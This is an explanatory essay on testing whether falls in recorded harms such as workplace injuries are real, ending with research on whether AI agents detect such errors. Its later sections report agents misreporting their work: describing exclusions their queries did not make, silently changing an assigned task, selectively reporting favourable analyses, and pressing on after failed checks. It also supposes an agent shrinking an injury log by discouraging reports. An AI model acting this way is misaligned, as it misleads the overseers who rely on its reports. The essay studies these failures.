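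### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that the supposed cause could not have affected, but that passes through the same recording process. If a company credits new blade guards for a drop in machine injuries, an analyst can look at recorded falls from ladders. Blade guards don't prevent those, so if they have dropped too, something else has changed.

The control can also supply the missing number in the break-even rule, which divides the change in records by the change in recording probability. Suppose that logged ladder falls dropped from 57 to 30. If the true number stayed the same, the recording probability fell to 53% of its old level. If recording of machine injuries worsened equally, then

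machine injuries in year 2 ÷ machine injuries in year 1 = 0.50 ÷ 0.53 = 0.95

Injuries would have fallen by about 5% rather than by half. Because the counts are so small, the 95% interval runs from roughly a 43% fall to a 58% rise. This is too wide to show whether injuries rose or fell, but it does narrowly exclude a fall of half.

A control fails if the cause affects it. Readmissions for conditions that Medicare's fines didn't cover are a doubtful control because the fines may have led hospitals to improve care for all patients. The control must also share the recording problem. If workers hide machine injuries because they fear blame for misusing the machine, but freely report ladder falls, the ladder figures will stay steady and the analyst will wrongly trust the log. Coston's test of discriminant validity uses a similar idea to check what a model's scores predict.

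### Capture–recapture

Researchers can use two incomplete lists of the same events to estimate how many events are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, *capture–recapture*, to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that an injury log has 120 injured workers, a local clinic's list has 100, and 40 people are on both. The clinic saw 40 of the 120 workers in the log, or one-third. If it also saw one-third of all injured workers, its 100 patients imply a total of 300:

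total = 120 × 100 ÷ 40 = 300

The two lists contain 180 different people, so another 120 are on neither. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 240 to 360.

Like the duplicate-report method for fallen trees, this calculation assumes independence, which here means that being in the log doesn't change a worker's chance of being on the clinic's list. Often it does. A supervisor who logs an injury may also send the worker to the clinic, and a bad injury is more likely to reach both lists. Let k be how many times as likely a logged worker is to appear on the clinic's list as an unlogged one. One-third of logged workers appear there, so 1/(3k) of unlogged workers do. The clinic has 60 unlogged patients, which means that there are 180k unlogged workers in all:

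total = 120 + 180k

| Relationship between the lists | k | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Logged workers are half as likely to visit the clinic | 0.5 | 210 |
| Independent | 1 | 300 |
| Logged workers are twice as likely to visit the clinic | 2 | 480 |

An analyst who assumes independence when k is 2 will miss 180 injuries. If logged workers tend to avoid the clinic because the company nurse has already treated them, the analyst will overestimate the total. She can't estimate k from the two lists, because any value fits the overlap of 40 equally well. A third list can show whether pairs of lists are related, but she still has to assume how all three interact.

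Matching errors also distort the estimate. If a clerk misspells names and finds only 30 of the 40 matches, the estimate rises from 300 to 400. An analyst following a trend needs k and the quality of matching to stay the same from year to year.

### Random audits

Ordinary records depend on somebody deciding to look, and the chance that they look varies between people and over time. In a random audit, the auditor sets that chance. If an inspectorate interviews 500 of a warehouse's 10,000 workers, chosen at random, each worker has a 5% chance of selection, so each injury it finds represents 20 across the workforce.

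Suppose 20 of the 500 people interviewed say a machine injured them in the second year. The estimate is 400 injuries, with a 95% interval of about 250 to 610. The audit is small, but it rules out a fall to 200. The auditor can also interview a larger share of a group she worries about, such as agency workers, if she gives each of its members less weight in the total.

An audit can't detect events that were lost before the point where it samples. HMIC's inspectors sampled crimes people had reported to the police, so they could estimate how many the police failed to record but not how many victims never reported. Similarly, interviews at the warehouse will miss workers who have left because of their injuries, and those who fear their supervisor will see their answers.

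Audits can also change the records they check. The Office for Statistics Regulation heard from police forces and others that some officers record doubtful crimes for fear of failing an inspection. The inspectorate estimates that several forces now record too many crimes. A warehouse that expects an audit of its log might start recording every scratch.

Random checks are especially useful where a model decides who gets investigated. If a child-welfare agency visited the families in a random 2% of the calls it would normally dismiss, it would get outcomes for cases that otherwise have none. But those visits would intrude on families the agency has no particular reason to suspect, so they need a stronger justification than a few extra interviews at a warehouse would.

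### Randomised and staggered deployment

An accurate model may not reduce harm, so an organisation has to test this by comparing outcomes with and without the system. In a randomised trial, some sites or staff are chosen at random to get the system. In a staggered deployment, everyone gets it eventually but on different dates, so sites that have it can be compared with sites still waiting in the same month. A national change in reporting rules then affects both groups. The comparison is much weaker if managers choose the order, because they may start with the best-run sites.

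In their paper on prediction and intervention, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In another study, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, which no test on past data would have revealed.

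Simple before-and-after comparisons are less reliable. Pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since its courts widely adopted algorithmic risk assessment, but Liu and colleagues warn that such tools often arrive with other reforms, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

Randomising a trial doesn't correct for a system's effect on how harm is recorded. Suppose that a safety system cuts the injury rate from 4% to 3.2% and also reminds supervisors to log injuries, raising the recording probability from 45% to 60%. Logged injuries rise from 1.8% to 1.9% of workers, so even a perfectly randomised trial that measured harm from the log would wrongly show a slight increase. The trial needs an outcome that the system can affect only by changing the harm itself, such as the results of a random audit.

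### Four levels of checking a proxy

Some organisations have a trusted measurement for a few cases and a cheap proxy for all of them. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a framework and free software for deciding whether to rely on the proxy. The researchers work at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. They divide the checks into four levels:

| Level | What the analyst checks |
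|---|---|
| Representativity | Whether the cases with trusted labels resemble the whole population |
| Unit | Whether the proxy agrees with the trusted label for individual cases |
| Estimate | Whether the proxy gives the same overall answer, such as the same rate |
| Domain | Whether the relationship holds at other times, in other places or under other interventions |

The order matters, as Meta found when it tried to estimate the share of scam accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but most came from a review queue full of accounts that somebody or something had already flagged. Experts judged 31.9% of the labelled accounts to be scams. After the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimate was 3.0%. (They altered the published figures somewhat for confidentiality.)

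The scam rate in a labelled sample can fall while the number of scams on the platform stays the same. Suppose a platform flags 4% of its accounts, and half of the flagged accounts and 1% of the rest are scams, so that about 3% of all accounts are scams. If flagged accounts make up 63% of the labelled sample, 32% of the sample will be scams. If reviewers later reduce the share of flagged accounts in the sample to 32%, only 17% of the sample will be scams.

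The researchers tested three proxies, one based on larger-scale human review and two on language models. The human-review proxy matched the experts' labels well in the original sample, but after reweighting it detected only 17.3% of scams. The other two detected about 30%. A standard correction adds the average gap between experts and proxy in the labelled sample to the proxy's overall estimate. It lowered the human-review proxy's estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted estimate, because the correction assumes that the labelled sample is representative. Meta rejected all three proxies.

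The 3.0% figure is also uncertain. A small number of accounts received much of the total weight, and the reweighting assumes that labelled and unlabelled accounts with the same recorded features are equally likely to be scams. Darmon and colleagues say that their framework tests statistical agreement, not causes. If both the experts and the proxy miss a new type of scam, the proxy could pass at every level while scams increase.

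A proxy can also be reliable enough for only one purpose. Meta wanted to judge experiments by a model's early prediction of unpaid bills, because the real figure takes at least 60 days to arrive. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the predicted and actual effects had the same sign. The team now uses the prediction to decide whether an effect is good or bad, and waits for the real figure when it needs the exact size.

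### Testing on a small budget

A team with little money should start with the break-even calculation, which takes minutes. It should then split its own records by reporter and severity, check whether entries have moved to neighbouring categories, and find a negative control. These checks might take an analyst a few days, and they can expose a large failure in reporting before the team spends anything on new data. They can't prove that a fall is real, since all the figures still come from the same institution.

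The team should next ask whether somebody else already counts the same harm. A hospital or insurer may be willing to share yearly totals, which cost far less than a new survey and raise fewer privacy problems than named records.

If the cheaper tests leave it unclear whether the fall is real, the remaining money should go to a small random audit. A company about to remove its safety supervisors should pay for the audit whatever those tests show, because a worker could lose a hand if the company is wrong. Interviewing 500 workers for 15 minutes each takes 125 hours. The cheaper tests still come first because they show which groups to sample more heavily and what to ask. Capture–recapture is usually a poorer use of the money, since it requires permission to match names and still depends on an unknown relationship between the lists.

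A trial normally comes last because it takes longest and tests whether a system works, not whether last year's fall was real. An organisation that already plans to introduce a system site by site is an exception, because it can choose the order of the sites at random with almost no extra work. It has to do this before the first site starts.

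## Whether AI systems can find these errors themselves

No model, however large, could have determined whether the drop in Florida's child-abuse allegations in spring 2020 meant less abuse or less reporting if it was fitted only to a table of the monthly allegations.

A language model's training text probably includes information missing from the table, such as that teachers report much of the abuse that reaches the authorities and that schools closed in March 2020. Given Florida's count, the model could connect these two facts and suggest looking at reports from school staff separately.

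Such text supplies only public facts. It won't show that a warehouse clerk began filing machine injuries under "first aid" last June. To find that out, the model would need access to the company's files or somebody to ask.

A model may also fail to use a public fact. *DataSage* (2025) describes a data-analysis agent (a language model that can run code) that misread a drop in business data. The drop coincided with the Spring Festival, a Chinese national holiday that disrupts commerce every year. The language model's training data almost certainly included the holiday, but the agent did not connect it to the drop.

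Background knowledge can also override the data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on data about a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". One version of the data showed that the drink was beneficial, and the other that it was harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four combinations. So each model was right only half the time. A model whose training text praises safety guards might just as readily accept a fall in recorded injuries as real.

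### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Perhaps a system that performs well enough must have worked out the causes itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for an agent that makes a decision in pursuit of a known objective while somebody changes its environment in specified ways. If the agent makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes, an observer can use its decisions alone to reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the objective.

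The proof works by finding the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a warehouse can hire a medic for the day at a cost of 1 unit, and the medic saves 5 units if someone is injured. Hiring is worthwhile when the chance of an injury is above 20%. An observer knows these costs but not the chance of an injury.

She tells the agent that the guards are off, but that with probability q something will rule out any injury that day. The agent stops hiring a medic when q reaches one-third. At that point the overall chance of an injury must be 20%, so the chance with the guards off is 0.20 ÷ (2/3), or 30%. She then tells it that the guards are on, but that with probability q an injury is certain. The agent starts hiring one when q reaches one-ninth. If r is the chance with the guards on, then (8/9)r + 1/9 = 0.20, so r is 10%. She has learned from the agent's hiring decisions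 that guards cut the chance of an injury from 30% to 10%.

Real agents fall short of the best result by an amount called *regret*. When regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also ran simulations with 1,000 randomly generated environments to see how regret affects the accuracy of the reconstruction.

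The theorem's conditions are demanding:

- The agent has to do well under every mixture of local changes to every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe. A local change resets or shifts a variable without reference to the others.
- The best decision must depend on the environment, and a few finely tuned environments are exceptions.
- The decision must not affect the environment. A medic who treats injuries without preventing them satisfies this condition, but supervisors, intensive care and police patrols don't.

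Richens and Everitt expect that the last condition can be relaxed. A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), makes this claim in its title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Related work includes *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026).

The theorem applies to a drop in workers' willingness to report, because that changes one variable in the causal diagram. It doesn't naturally cover selection bias, so it has little bearing on a court that sees outcomes only for the defendants it releases.

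A good score on held-out entries from an injury log is far from enough to meet these conditions, because it covers only one environment and one set of reporting habits. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had a treatment. To judge their risks without retraining, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases. The pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death would fail in the reverse case, where a hospital stops giving intensive care to patients with asthma.

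The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data aren't enough to identify the causes, the agent can't learn them from those data, and so can't adapt to all the changes.

Even an agent that met every condition could pursue the wrong goal. Suppose its objective is a short injury log. To do well under every change, it must have learned that injuries and reporting both affect the log. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective that depends on the same variables. The agent could therefore use what it knows equally well to prevent injuries or to discourage reports.

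### The dispute over language models

Pearl argues that a system can't go beyond association if it learns only from passive observation. Language models seem to be a counterexample, since they learn by predicting text and can still answer many causal questions.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, reply that such models "cannot be causal". Text contains causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. A model can learn which words go together in statements of these facts and repeat them without having inferred the facts from data, such as data about smokers. The researchers conjecture that this explains the models' successes, though their experiments suggested that the models of the time were poor even at repeating such facts.

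In the same year, Kıcıman and colleagues published more favourable results in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. According to Du and colleagues, the results showed that language models could infer causal relationships from the names of variables alone, and did so better than traditional statistical methods. This doesn't refute the parrot hypothesis, because a variable's name is what a model would need to recall something from its training text. The two sides disagree about what the success means, and only a test using causal relationships that no text describes could distinguish between their interpretations.

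Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, took a position between the two. They thought models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, much as a group of experts would, but couldn't yet discover new knowledge or guide high-stakes decisions precisely enough.

Models were unreliable even at recall. In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) asked models to pick out confounders in the Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease study for which experts had published lists of confounders. The models were only slightly more likely to choose the experts' confounders than other variables, although text about the lists was in their training data. Their answers also changed with the order of the multiple-choice options. All these results come from models that developers have since replaced.

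A model that only memorises scientific facts could still help check a fall in records. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) points out that such a model can supply the known parts of a causal diagram. For example, repeating that teachers report abuse would have been enough to cast doubt on Florida's count. Memorised facts would not help when the cause is new or local, as with the warehouse clerk.

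### Scores with and without hints

To be useful, a model has to point out possible errors without being asked. Du and colleagues used a benchmark called CausalPitfalls to measure how much hints matter. It covers 15 problems, including selection bias and Simpson's paradox, with five wordings of each. Each of the resulting 75 questions comes with an invented data set. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest wording names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

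The researchers tested ten models, giving them the data directly or letting them write code to analyse it. GPT-4o graded the answers against a hidden rubric. Its scores differed from those of three statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum score. The table shows four of the stronger models, where 100% is a perfect score.

| Model | Direct, most hints | Direct, no hints | With code, most hints | With code, no hints |
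|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60.7% | 17.8% | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46.4% | 16.4% | 55.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 7.7% | 57.8% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 8.3% | 39.7% | 18.3% |

Without hints, every model lost at least two-fifths of its score, and most lost more than half. The easiest wording also asks for adjusted rates and confidence intervals, so a model given the hardest wording might lose some points for omitting these unrequested details rather than for failing to notice the problem.

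### Newer models on confounded and filtered data

These scores are also out of date, but two benchmarks from 2026 test much newer models on related tasks. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives an agent a story, a data set and a question. For some questions, the right response is that the data aren't sufficient to answer them. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it.

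All twelve models in the study worked out the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in whether they identified what it implied. The most common reasoning error was to answer that an effect could be determined when it couldn't. This usually happened when the story included an *instrument*, a variable like the subsidy that affects the outcome only through the treatment. A subsidy provides information about the farmers whose decisions it changes, but without further assumptions it doesn't determine the average effect across all farms.

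On the more realistic of two exams, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, which include those where it should decline to answer. The other models passed between 59% and 81%. Leban and colleagues report that models that answer nearly every answerable question correctly still decline only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models' 95% intervals also contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the interval was centred on the true value but too narrow.

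The second benchmark, *ACED-Bench* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), makes the agent decide what to investigate. It describes an invented production system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, whose output has dropped. The agent has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a repair. The researchers then simulate the repair's effect on the true objective, which the agent never sees. A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

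| What makes the data misleading | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded variable looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The records leave out some cases | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| One control changes the reported outcome but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

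The third row is less encouraging than it looks. The test resembles the case of a company that improves its injury log without improving safety, but an agent can pass by finding the control that works, without noticing that another control changes only the reading. The fourth row is more worrying because declines in recorded events often have several causes at once, as Florida's may have had.

The agents also had to explain the mechanism. GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the mechanism correctly in only 43% of its attempts, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them repaired about 51% of the systems. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, repaired about 53%.

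Chen and colleagues ran a companion test in which the question states the comparison to make. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the basic questions correctly in one set-up, but fewer than 4% of its attempts on the repair test met both criteria. This gap measures more than noticing, because a repair also requires finding the right dose or combination. GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern, answering only 62% of the basic questions correctly in the same set-up.

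The repair test also removes a language model's main advantage, its general knowledge. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowledge about greenhouses or hospitals is an unreliable guide. A model that did badly on this test might still recognise that closing schools reduces reports of abuse.

### Finding a fault and carrying on

An agent that recognises a fault in the data still has to change what it does next. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do so, using 97 tasks that resemble factory quality-control projects. For instance, an agent should check a gauge before analysing its measurements. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the measurements or can't distinguish at least five categories, the check fails and the agent should stop or take another route. Each task with a failed check has a counterpart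 in which the same check passes.

Across 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of cases where they should have continued and 19% of cases where they shouldn't have. They often had the information they needed. In 272 cases, an agent correctly reported the result of a failed check, but in 201 of these it still took the wrong route.

This scoring is strict because running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent's report ignores the result. Quality-control experts therefore read a sample of reports from 11 of the models. They estimated that the reports acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped, with an interval of 31% to 61%.

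Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop helped some of them. The top-scoring model went from 23% to 79% on failed checks, but its score on passed checks dropped from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% on failed checks without getting worse on passed ones. Even with permission to stop, 12 of the 13 models were right less than half the time when a check failed.

A failed gauge check is much like learning that workers have stopped reporting injuries. The calculations can still be done, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the data. An agent that behaved the same way with an injury log might write a paragraph about under-reporting, then still rank the warehouses by their logged injuries.

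Other research describes similar gaps between what an agent writes and what it does. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may say it has excluded trial accounts from a count while its database query includes them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which the model GLM-5.2 was supposed to measure prediction accuracy but instead built a model of technology adoption, using weights it had chosen itself. Its report listed five limitations but did not mention that it had changed the task or that the weights determined the main result. A long list of caveats is therefore poor evidence that an agent has found the most important one.

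Agents can even create a false drop in the number of records by leaving out data. In a case from *DAComp* (2025), an agent overlooked two data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. If the complete total had been the same the year before, comparing the two years would have shown a 23% drop caused entirely by the omission.

An agent's choice of analysis can also depend on what it expects to find. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned agents opposing beliefs and gave them the same data and question, on subjects from public health to political science. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tried several analyses and tended to report one that suited their assigned belief.

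*Inference after coding agents* (2026) found no sign that agents studying immigration slanted their main result to suit the prompt. The same analysis, which found negative effects, came first in 13 of 20 runs with a prompt that favoured immigration and 11 of 20 with a prompt that opposed it. But the agents tried several analyses and more often selected the statistically significant ones. A manager who asks an agent to document a safety improvement should therefore ask to see every analysis it ran.

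### Why training can reward the wrong number

Peng and colleagues don't claim to know why agents carry on after a failed check, but the mathematics of training is enough to produce this behaviour in one situation. Suppose a child-protection agency trains a language model further on reports from a year when schools were closed. As in the earlier example, 20% of schoolchildren are maltreated, but only 4% have a report. The model writes an explanation and then gives a probability, which the agency scores against the reports using log-loss.

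| Probability the model gives | Expected loss against reports | Expected loss against true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.168 | 0.676 |
| 20% | 0.279 | 0.500 |

Training on the reports pushes the model towards 4%, even if its explanation correctly says that closed schools hid most of the cases, because the loss depends only on the number. Rewarding good explanations as well wouldn't solve the problem, since the highest-scoring answer would then be a correct explanation followed by 4%. The wrong number scores best from the start, unlike with an over-optimised reward model, which goes wrong only after a lot of training.

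The last column shows that the incentive reverses if the agency scores the model against true cases. The agency can't observe all true cases, but it could use the results of a random audit. Without an audit, it might do better to read the explanation and disregard the number.

### The missing test

No published benchmark appears to isolate the error of reading fewer records as less harm. Chen and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't yet cover change over time or measurement error. Leban and colleagues include noisy measurements, but they also give the agent the true values for some rows. Those rows work like an audit, which an analyst with only an injury log lacks. *InterveneBench* (2026) has models design studies of real social policies from background information. General knowledge should help with that, but designing a study is a different task from judging what a drop in a count means.

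A suitable test could give an agent files on several invented warehouses, each with a log showing a drop from 180 injuries to 90. One file would contain invoices for safer machines and an independent survey showing fewer injuries. Another would contain a memo announcing a bonus for months without injuries and a clinic's list showing no improvement. A third would contain no such evidence. The agent would have to decide which warehouses to inspect, and its instructions would not mention reporting. An agent that trusted every drop would skip the second warehouse, while one that distrusted every drop would inspect the first unnecessarily. The agent should ask for an audit of the third.

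Using invented warehouses would also stop agents from answering from memory. *DSGym* (2026) found that agents could answer many questions in three prominent data-analysis benchmarks even without the data files. Repeating the test with a direct question about under-reporting would show how many agents can explain the problem but don't notice it on their own.
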